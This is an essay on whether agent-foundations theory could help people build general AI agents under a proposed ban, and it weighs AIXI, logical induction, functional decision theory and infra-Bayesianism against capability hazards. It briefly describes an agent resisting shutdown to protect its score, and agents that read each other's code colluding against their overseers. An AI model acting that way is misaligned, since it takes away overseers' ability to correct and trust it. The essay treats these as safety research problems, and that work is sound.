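# Capability hazards of agent-foundations theory under a ban on general AI agents

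## What a ban on general agents would forbid and what agent foundations studies

Agent foundations is a small field within AI safety. Its researchers try to state mathematically what an agent is and how agents can reason, decide, learn and optimize. Their main aim is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. But a good enough theory of agents might also help someone build one, which complicates any plan to outlaw the most powerful AI agents while theorists work out how to make them safe.

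A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many domains by modelling the world, planning and acting with little human direction. The ban would forbid building general agents or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every domain), but would still allow narrow systems and tools. A violator is any state, company, group or person that tries to build a banned system.

### The forbidden class

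In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines what he wants to prevent by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Many systems have one or two of these. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can do nothing else, and DeepMind's AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. Aguirre reserves the term "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts and could run a company or do original research without help. Superintelligence would exceed that level.

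Aguirre treats everything short of the triple combination as potential "Tool AI", which people may build with varying degrees of supervision. This broad category includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. General systems of human but not superhuman ability would also stay legal, as would "oracles" that answer questions and do not act. Aguirre admits that the border is not sharp, because a very capable and general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

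To enforce the ban, he would cap the computation that goes into any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and cap the running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. These caps mainly target superintelligence. A cap that also stopped AGI would have to be very low, so against AGI he relies more on licensing and on strict liability, under which developers are responsible for harm even if no one can prove fault. He concedes that better algorithms could force the cap downward or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

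Aguirre does not intend the ban to be permanent. According to the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". Lifting the ban would therefore require someone to work out what would justify such a guarantee.

As of December 2026, no such ban is in force anywhere. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some kinds of AI system and regulates others, but Aguirre points out that it does not prevent companies from developing AGI or superintelligence.

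### The questions of the field

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who started one of the field's research programmes, told Will Petillo in an interview that researchers want to know what it means mathematically for an algorithm to be an agent, which kinds of agent are possible, and what each kind can and cannot do. By her informal definition, an agent has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world it is part of, and uses the model to make long-term plans. This definition covers humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. The work consists of making it exact and deriving what follows from it.

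Even basic terms such as "optimization" are unsettled. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2023) describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. A ball rolling downhill seems to fit that description, and perhaps a bottle cap does too, since it keeps the water in the bottle instead of letting it spread over the floor. A definition has to classify cases like these defensibly before anyone can use it to decide whether a trained neural network contains an optimizer.

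Four larger problems have occupied much of the field.

One problem in agent foundations is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. A chess program is not part of the board it reasons about, but an agent that manages a building's electricity might run on a computer in that building. A complete model of the building would include the computer, and therefore the model itself, and so on without end. The agent might also cut off its own power. Standard mathematical ideals of a rational agent, such as AIXI, place the agent outside its world and so don't address this problem.

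Another concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of zero or one that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, because the definition of pi already fixes the digit. A person who cannot do the calculation would sensibly say one in ten. Any real agent has limited computing time and is constantly in this position, so a theory of agents needs rules for such estimates. Logical induction is the best-known attempt to provide them.

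Decision theory faces a problem when others can predict an agent's choices. Suppose a company leaves its bargaining to a program, and a rival obtains a copy. The rival runs the copy, finds that it gives in to threats, and makes a threat. If the copy had refused, the rival would have had less reason to threaten. So the program's way of choosing affects what happens to it before it makes any choice. Functional decision theory is one proposal for how an agent should reason in such cases.

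Agent foundations also studies correctability, which the field calls corrigibility. An agent that runs a warehouse might be scored on the number of orders it ships. A shutdown for repairs lowers the score, so an agent that plans well has a reason to prevent one. If its makers award points for shutting down, it may have a reason to cause a shutdown. Theorists look for a type of goal that leads the agent neither to resist correction nor to seek it, and that persists when the agent rewrites parts of itself.

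Results on any of these could be useful under a ban even before anyone relied on them to build something. *Our research agenda*, from Dovetail, a small research group that Altair leads, proposes to turn the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI into theorems, partly to give regulation a firmer basis. Altair also aims to develop a test for whether a given system is an agent, which would help an inspector. Dovetail hopes to judge how dangerous a system is from its general structure, including how closely that structure resembles an ideal agent's, but someone violating the ban might use the same measure to guide the design of an agent.

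### Who does the work

Very few people work on agent foundations. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists eight names under that heading, among them Altair, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, but does not estimate the number of staff. For related theory, it estimates that three full-time workers pursue Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which is best known for a theory called infra-Bayesianism. It gives estimates of one to ten each for work on agents that modify themselves, on how different minds come to share concepts, and on two strands of corrigibility. Some people probably appear under more than one heading, so the total is a few dozen at most, compared with more than 500 who train existing models to behave better. These figures are rough because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

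The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of the field began, has turned to policy and public outreach. Kosoy attributes the change to its leaders' belief that too little time remains to develop the theory. Others have continued the research. In April 2026 the forum LessWrong, where much of this work appears, listed a third symposium on safety applications of algorithmic information theory and machine learning.

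### Why a ban would favour theory

Unlike most research on AI safety, agent foundations does not need an AI system to study, by its practitioners' account. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, writes that he spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The agents he wants to understand did not exist when he wrote, and he thought it would be too dangerous to create one to study. In his view, existing models did not show the behaviour that interested him. A ban would prevent experiments on general agents but barely affect work of this kind.

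One reader of the post objected that people need experiments to find out whether a piece of mathematics describes the world. The critic argued that most elegant formalisms never describe anything, and that people remember the exceptions because they are rare. The critic added that theorists could test their ideas on humans and on current AI models, which are agents to some degree. Another reader cited Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Turing machines as cases where hard thinking came first. The critic replied that ideas of that kind succeeded only after experimenters had corrected them.

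The dispute is relevant to the theory's danger as well as its usefulness. If the critic is right that the theory applies poorly to real systems, it won't help a violator much either. Under a ban, researchers could still follow the critic's remedy by testing the theory on people and permitted AI tools, but a theory that passed those tests would be more useful to everyone, including violators.

Advocates of the work also think it is the best use of the time a ban would gain. Kosoy told Petillo that policies delaying dangerous AI only gain time, and that people should work on theoretical foundations whether or not the delay comes. Altair's support in 2023 was more qualified. He thought one additional person would do more good slowing AI down than joining him in agent foundations, but he stayed with theory because he was better at it. A ban that held would do much of the slowing by law, which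 on his reasoning strengthens the case for putting the next recruit into theory.

### Capability hazard

In the same interview, Kosoy declined to speculate about what might make AI more powerful, saying "it's not good information to have out there". She was guarding against a capability hazard, the risk that a research result helps someone build a more powerful AI system, whatever its author intended.

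In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Capability hazard is a form of what he calls development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge gives people new powers that have bad consequences. In his example, physicists in the decades before the Second World War studied quanta and particles, many of them for the joy of discovery, and laid the theoretical foundations of the atomic bomb.

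Altair finds encouragement in the same history. He notes that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right at the first attempt, and he hopes that a theory of agents could do as much for safe AI. He also cites the theory of quantum computing and programming languages devised before there were computers to run them. These are fair examples of theory preceding experiment, but the theory also helped people build the technology.

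Capability hazards differ from two other dangers with similar names. The first is information that harms the person who learns it. Bostrom describes a dying mother who would spend her last days in despair if a letter about her son's death reached her in time. A theorem about agents can be a capability hazard without harming its reader. The second is the misuse of a finished system, as when a government turns a database that works as designed against its own citizens or, in AI, when a criminal uses a lawful chatbot to write malware. Controls on access and use can address that misuse. A capability hazard arises earlier, while someone is still trying to work out how to build the dangerous system.

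Bostrom also sorts hazards by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Agent foundations produces little such data, since a theorem about idealized agents contains no code or trained network. It is more likely to create an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough for a prepared developer to fill in the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Sometimes just learning that something is possible gives useful guidance, and a proof that some kind of agent can exist might provide this.

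An *attention hazard* can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of approaches to consider, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. A paper on why a certain design for agents would be especially hard to control might steer such a person toward that design without containing anything new. Secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that an idea is being hidden may conclude that it is worth having.

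MIRI stopped publishing its research by default in 2018 because it worried about such effects, and the draft international agreement it issued in 2025 would monitor or ban some categories of AI research. Whether measures like these make sense for the theory of agents depends on whether the theory could help a violator build a general agent and, if so, whether a ban would have to control the publication of research meant to make such agents safe.

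## The steps from a theory of agency to a working agent

Results in agent foundations usually describe what an ideal agent would do. Someone violating the ban would need software that runs on real hardware, and turning a result into such software takes several kinds of work. The danger of a published result depends on how much of that work remains and who could do it.

### From concept to trained system

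People have completed every step for chess. They began with a clear concept, the best move against a strong opponent. Mathematicians turned it into a formal criterion, which defines the best move as one that secures the best result a player can force, whatever the opponent replies. A criterion defines the right answer but need not provide a way to find it. A computable procedure for chess is easy to describe. It follows every line of play to its end and then works backwards, but there are too many lines for any computer to finish. In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed an efficient procedure that stops the search after some moves and estimates who is ahead. Programmers turned such methods into working code. Much later DeepMind produced a trained system, AlphaZero, whose neural network learned to make these estimates by playing against itself.

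Each step calls for different people. The few dozen theorists of agent foundations work on concepts and criteria. Showing that a criterion has a computable procedure takes a logician or a theoretical computer scientist. Algorithm designers, a far larger profession, look for an efficient procedure, and usually have to accept approximate answers or restrict the problem. A competent software team can write the code. Training a general system requires data, engineers and large numbers of chips, which in practice only a state or a large company can supply.

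AI systems now do part of this work too. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists recent examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A violator with such tools would need fewer specialists to turn a formal criterion into working code.

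Builders can also skip the early steps. Kosoy told Petillo that people found many details of deep learning, the method behind current AI, by trial and error, and that nobody has a good theory of why they work. So a theory of agency is one possible source of help to someone violating the ban, and readers can use the chain of steps to judge how much a given result would help.

### AIXI and its approximations

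Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideal general agent. The agent deals with an unknown environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at step $t$ like this:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

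$a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the subscripts number the steps. The agent plans ahead to step $t+m$. The square brackets contain the total reward over those steps. Each $\sum$ before the brackets runs over the observations and rewards that might come at one step, and each $\max$ stands for the agent's best action at a later step. The $\arg\max$ gives $a_t^*$, the present action with the highest score.

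The last sum gives the probabilities. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. The condition under the sum restricts it to programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, plus the future it is considering. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If a lamp has flashed on every other step for a hundred steps, a program that alternates forever is shorter than one that alternates for exactly a hundred steps and then stops, so it gets more weight.

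A builder can therefore treat AIXI as two parts. The last sum is a predictor, which works out what is likely to happen after any series of actions. Everything to its left is a planner, which uses the predictions to choose an action. No agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the weights AIXI gives them, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

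AIXI is a formal criterion that no program can compute. The last sum in its definition covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no general method can tell which ones.

Veness and colleagues got further by replacing each part with an approximation that needs less computation. Their predictor uses only the most recent bits of the agent's experience, up to 96 in their tests, and averages over many models of how the next bit depends on them. Their planner samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. In the version of Pacman they used, the agent has four moves and 65,536 possible observations, so an exact plan only four steps ahead would have to cover more than 10^21 futures. Their planner used 500 samples per move.

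The resulting program learned to play several small games without being given their rules, though some settings were adjusted for each game. On an ordinary workstation it came close to the best possible play in mazes, in noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and in a poker game with three cards. Noughts and crosses took 500,000 steps of experience and about four seconds of search per move. In Pacman, where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to add random exploration, because planning exploration in the ideal way took too much computation.

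Later work has improved the design, but it remains in this class. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets the predictor use background knowledge in logical form. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops the planner and has the agent predict its own future reward for each action. With limited computing power, its program beat the earlier one, but the tests were three toy games: the same poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a grid of sixteen squares.

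Researchers have written working programs based on AIXI, but none is close to a general agent. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, write that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

### Logical induction

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that are still unproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The market sets new prices every day while a separate, slow process produces proofs.

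Under the logical induction criterion, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This condition forces many kinds of good behaviour. For instance, if the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a simple trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices have to settle. If shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" kept selling for 5 cents across many unpredictable digits, a trader who bought them all would grow rich, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

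Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it pools the traders into one firm, giving less weight to those further down its list. It searches by brute force for prices at which the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. These gains total at most a dollar over all time, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can make unlimited profits.

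This takes logical induction only one step further than AIXI, to a procedure that a computer could in principle carry out exactly. The running time has no definite value because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. It is also impossible to calculate in advance how long any logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement. If a program could calculate this, it could decide whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and then checking the statement's price, and logicians have long known that no program can decide this.

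Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't make decisions, not even about which questions deserve more thought. To use it, a builder would need a far smaller set of traders and a fast way to set prices, and would then have to find out which guarantees still held.

### Functional decision theory

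Functional decision theory completes fewer of these steps. MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed it in 2017 for cases like the company whose rival has a copy of its bargaining program. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function, considers what would follow from each possible output, and chooses the one with the best consequences. Anyone who computes the same function gets the same output, so if the program refuses a threat, the copy refuses it too.

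The difficulty is working out what would follow from each option. Suppose the program gives in to threats. To compare its options, it has to consider what would happen if it refused. But the output of a program on a given input is a mathematical fact, just as it is a fact that 7 is prime. To consider refusing, the program therefore has to reason from a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a false statement. Once it has proved that it gives in, it can prove both that refusing would bring ruin and that refusing would bring a fortune.

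Physical suppositions cause less trouble. To work out what would have happened if a coin had landed heads, people change the coin in their model of causes and effects and leave everything earlier alone. There is no accepted rule for which mathematical facts to change along with a program's output. The output of an exact copy should presumably change too, but it is unclear whether the same holds for a translation into another programming language with a few small errors, or for a rough imitation that agrees with the original nine times in ten. Answering such questions would require a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has.

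In thought experiments, the author stipulates which predictions depend on the agent's function, so the calculation can be done. A real agent would have to find these dependencies for itself. Without a method for finding them, no one can write a general algorithm, and functional decision theory has only part of a formal criterion. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) listed counterfactuals among the central problems of decision theory. MIRI rated its progress in that area as modest in each of the three previous years and expected the same for 2018.

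Logical induction is not enough to turn the theory into a working agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a logical inductor could estimate the chance that another program will cooperate before the proof is finished. But the agent also needs to know what the other program would do if the agent chose differently, and an agent that has learned that it always gives in has almost no basis for estimating that.

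One narrow case does have a computable solution. A program searches for a proof, up to a length $k$, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When the opponent is its own copy, this seems circular, since the statement to be proved is true only if the search succeeds. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) resolves this with a bounded form of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If the proof system can show, for all large enough $k$, that the statement is true whenever it has a proof within length $k$, then such a proof exists for every $k$ above some threshold. Both copies find it and cooperate. A builder could program this, but trying every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with $k$, and the method covers only agents that can read each other's code.

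### Infra-Bayesianism

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This is rarely true for an agent in a world with other agents as complex as itself. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe the environment only partially. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of the single distribution used in ordinary probability theory, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set.

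Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study the simplest setting of this kind. A learner picks one of several options in each of $T$ rounds. An adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees an outcome and gets a reward. They measure the learner's shortfall, or regret, by

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

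Here $x_t$ is the option chosen in round $t$, $y_t$ is the outcome, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. $V^*$ is the best reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could count on. Each option has a worst average reward that the hypothesis allows, and $V^*$ is the highest of these.

Suppose a shop can buy from one of two suppliers. The first earns the shop an average of between 4 and 9 a day, and the second between 5 and 6. Then $V^*$ is 5, the higher of the two minimum averages. If the first supplier would earn the shop 9 every day, a shop that stays with the second and earns 5 still has no regret by this measure. The guarantee limits how far the learner falls below this safe level, but it allows the learner to miss opportunities.

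Kosoy had shown that for a large class of these problems a learner can keep its regret proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, $T$, so its average shortfall per round falls tenfold when $T$ grows a hundredfold. But that proof did not establish whether a computer could work out the learner's choices in reasonable time. The new paper gives an algorithm that does so for the special case in which the rewards are linear and each hypothesis consists of linear equations. The algorithm's running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem, and its regret is nearly the same. The paper also shows that several small generalizations are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

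Infra-Bayesianism has therefore produced an efficient procedure for its special case. No other theory here has come as far except AIXI, whose approximations run but lose most of its generality. But the special case is still far from agency. A choice in one round does not affect which options or outcomes are possible in the next, so there is nothing to plan. A theory for agents would need comparable algorithms for environments that the agent's actions change.

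### How a result could help a builder

Theory might help by narrowing the search for a design. AIXI's split into predictor and planner suggests making the predictor as general as possible and then adding a planner. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some theoretical support to training a large model on broad data and then adding planning and decision-making. This would have helped a designer in 2000 choose among many possible approaches. Developers in 2026 already build agents in roughly this way, and Genewein and colleagues say the theory was not the main driver of modern AI, so the theory has less left to contribute.

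A theory of agency could also supply a training objective. Developers train language models to minimize log-loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to what comes next. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that a large enough model trained this way could in principle approach the ideal predictor in AIXI. AIXI also provides a measure of intelligence, the average reward an agent would earn over all computable environments, but nobody can compute it or train on it directly. The infra-Bayesian criterion is more usable because a designer could train a system against a simulated adversary that always picks the worst outcome a hypothesis permits.

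Some results reduce computation. Kim and Lee's agent makes each decision much faster than its predecessor because it has no planner, and Kosoy and Pathak provide a fast algorithm where none existed. Such results deserve the most attention in an assessment of capability hazards, because they come late in the steps from theory to working agent and a programmer can use them without understanding the theory.

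A result may also remove a failure that blocks a design. AIXI, which is defined as separate from its environment, can model neither itself nor other agents like it. Genewein and colleagues report that an extension of the theory handles both problems on paper. If agents of some future type kept failing for this reason, their makers could learn from such an extension what to fix.

Negative results can help in the same way, by showing what an agent design lacks. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how others showed that it might never do so if its initial probabilities were badly chosen, and that extra exploration can reduce the problem. A related theorem, which Kim and Lee cite, rules out this kind of optimality for any agent that never acts at random. Their agent sometimes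 acts at random, and they prove that it gets as close to optimal as its designer likes.

Other impossibility results are less useful to a builder. Knowing that a logical inductor can have no timetable for convergence may save some wasted effort, but it does not suggest a better design. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results fall in between. They identify problems with no known fast exact method, and so direct algorithm designers to the special case that has one. A result's usefulness to a builder depends on whether its proof identifies an assumption that a designer could change.

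### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

In a public account of MIRI's research plans, Soares (2018) offered two analogies for how a successful theory of alignment might affect capabilities.

One example was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, and each operation returns a new pair of bounds. The square root of a number between 4 and 9, for example, lies between 2 and 3. This method guarantees that the true answer lies within the bounds, but it doesn't make the calculation faster. Discovering it therefore carried no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which modern AI depends. Soares thought that researchers should spread results of this kind as widely as possible.

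His other analogy was probability theory. It cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. Soares was much less sure that publishing a result like this would do good, which was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping its research private.

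AIXI is clearly closer to probability theory than to a working agent. It only describes how to predict and plan well, and offers no assurance about any existing system. Systems derived directly from it play toy games, as expected of a general theory this far from an efficient procedure.

Logical induction belongs in the same category. It extends probability to questions that ordinary probability theory cannot handle, and Soares suggested that real AI systems might well use probabilistic reasoning in mathematics. An efficient version could help any agent judge which calculations are worth finishing. But he also said that machine-learning researchers were not using it. He valued it because it answered a question that had confused people, and the hazard is in what someone might later build on that answer.

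Neither analogy fits functional decision theory well, because it would not make an agent's calculations faster or bound their errors. A finished version would give an agent a kind of power by making it harder to threaten and better at cooperating with copies of itself, but that power might not serve the agent's maker. *Math for AI safety* warns that agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.

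Infra-Bayesianism offers some assurance and some capability. The value $V^*$ works much like the lower end of an interval. The agent can count on that level of reward, but may give up better outcomes to secure it. The theory also yields learners for environments too complex for the agent to model fully, which a general agent would face all the time. If Kosoy and Pathak's methods ever extend to planning, even builders who don't care about guarantees may want to use them.

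### Whether alignment theory must explain how agents work

There is a general argument that Soares's probability case is the more likely one. A theory that ensures an agent pursues the intended goals has to specify what it means for a system to have a goal, how the system represents the world, and how it uses both to make plans. Someone building an agent wants to know the same things. Soares called alignment and capabilities work "close enough neighbors" that many alignment insights might be relevant to capabilities until someone shows otherwise.

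Kosoy's account of the goal strengthens the argument. She told Petillo that harmlessness alone is easy, since a program that does nothing is harmless. In her view, people need aligned systems that can defend them against dangerous ones, and such systems would have to surpass humans at modelling the world and making long-term plans. A theory adequate to that task would have to apply to very capable agents, and might well include a design for one. Some of MIRI's research in 2018 had a similar aim. Soares described a search for new foundations for optimization that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, but would be transparent and easier to align. He said these methods need not be as fast or convenient as existing ones, but a new and broadly applicable way to produce optimizers would still help people build them.

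The reply is that people can often check or restrain a system without knowing how to build it. Anyone who can multiply can check a proposed factorization, though finding the factors may take an enormous search. An electrician can fit a circuit breaker without knowing how to make the appliances on the circuit. Soares's own example of a method that provides only assurance is interval arithmetic. An inspector enforcing a ban would need even less, perhaps only a test for recognizing agents, like the one Altair hopes to develop.

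This reply is right about many properties, but agency is a hard case. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A practical verifier would therefore have to require builders to submit systems in a form that can be checked. Working out such a form is design work that a violator could learn from. But restrictions that make a system easier to check usually make it slower or less flexible, and a violator with no interest in assurance could ignore them.

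Building a capable agent also takes less theory than aligning one. Soares thought that people could reach general AI without a clear concept of optimization, by trying variations and keeping what works, as evolution did in producing human brains. Kosoy agrees that brute force could produce capable agents before anyone knows how to align them. Someone who wants to align an agent therefore needs the theory, but someone who only wants to build one can do without it as long as brute force is available. A ban would try to remove that option.

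A theory meant only for verification could share its concepts and formal criteria with a theory for building agents. The remaining work would differ, since testing for agency requires an efficient way to examine a system, while building an agent requires an efficient way to predict and plan. Someone using the shared results to build an agent would therefore still have most of the steps to complete. That limits the immediate danger of publishing the results, but it also makes the eventual danger hard to judge. Soares thought it very hard to know which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later.

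## How often theory and safety research have raised capabilities

Soares wrote eight years ago that the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear, so some early effects of agent foundations could be visible by now. There appears to be no public record of a deployed AI system that uses logical induction, functional decision theory or a formal theory of embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about). Developers' usual methods also leave out embedded agency. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developers in 2025 first trained a large model to predict text and then improved it by model-free reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past and treats the agent as separate from its environment.

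### Agent theory at Google

The same paper is nevertheless a clear sign that agent foundations has reached a leading AI company. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, want agents that can negotiate and cooperate with other agents that are also learning, which current methods do poorly. They use Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's concept of embedded agency, along with reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015 while Fallenstein worked at MIRI. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle.

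The agent in their theory predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, with the agent and any other agents inside it, so what it learns about itself is also evidence about agents that resemble it. Suppose two copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Under standard game theory, each copy should betray the other. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents settle into a stable pattern of play if the true universe is among their hypotheses. They use reflective oracles to define a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and includes every computable universe.

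Nobody could run this ideal agent, since no ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. But a builder could act on the paper's criticism of current training. Language-model agents already predict both observations and actions, and developers mostly use this ability as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The theory suggests that developers should keep using the predictions, so that the agent prepares for how others will change. This would be an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it gives builders a direction for research but no algorithm. They would still have to test whether it produces better agents.

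In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that, in a simplified setting, an agent cannot become general without learning how its world works. Some AI designers had hoped it could, because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn.

Their environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent sees everything. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in a row. It need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

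$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an action works half the time, and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, an observer can estimate the action's probability of success to within 0.1 from the agent's choices. Ten times the precision would require goals with about a hundred times as many sub-goals.

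In the proof, an examiner offers the agent two mutually exclusive goals, and the agent's choice shows which is more achievable. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door ten times and choose whether to aim for at most three openings or more than three. By changing the threshold, the examiner can work out how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error in the estimates fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent always failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumptions. A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no model.

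Richens and colleagues conclude that designers may as well build a world model in explicitly, since an agent has to learn one anyway. This is a modest contribution to capabilities. It narrows the search for a design but does not explain how to learn an accurate world model, which the theorem implies a general agent needs. Many builders were already moving toward explicit world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) links the growing interest in such models to advances in generative modelling, video prediction, robotics and language models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part. This makes the theorem more relevant to real machines, but the paper still supplies no training method.

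The procedure for extracting a model from an agent's behaviour is closer to something a programmer could use. Richens and colleagues suggest it for safety, since people could check a capable agent's plans against the extracted model. It requires an agent that is already capable, so it offers little to a violator still trying to build one.

### Learning from human feedback

Safety researchers who worked directly on AI systems have had much larger effects. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards alignment. He wanted a simple version in use so that researchers would work on its deeper failures, such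 as behaviour that looks good to a human judge but is harmful. A team at OpenAI finished its first project applying RLHF to language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, that other people would have developed RLHF as its commercial value grew, and that safety researchers were too few to account for much of the field's progress. He also thought that holding the method back would only have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more abrupt jump later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

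Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He asked why, if the method had been so obvious, no other capabilities-focused lab had set it up in the year and a half after GPT-3 came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group.

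Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its free, convenient chat interface and to a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. In the comparisons he had seen, a model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than its predecessor, which was trained on approved examples. Habryka later called Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, economically unviable and took it as proof that the alternatives to RLHF were inadequate. But he relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

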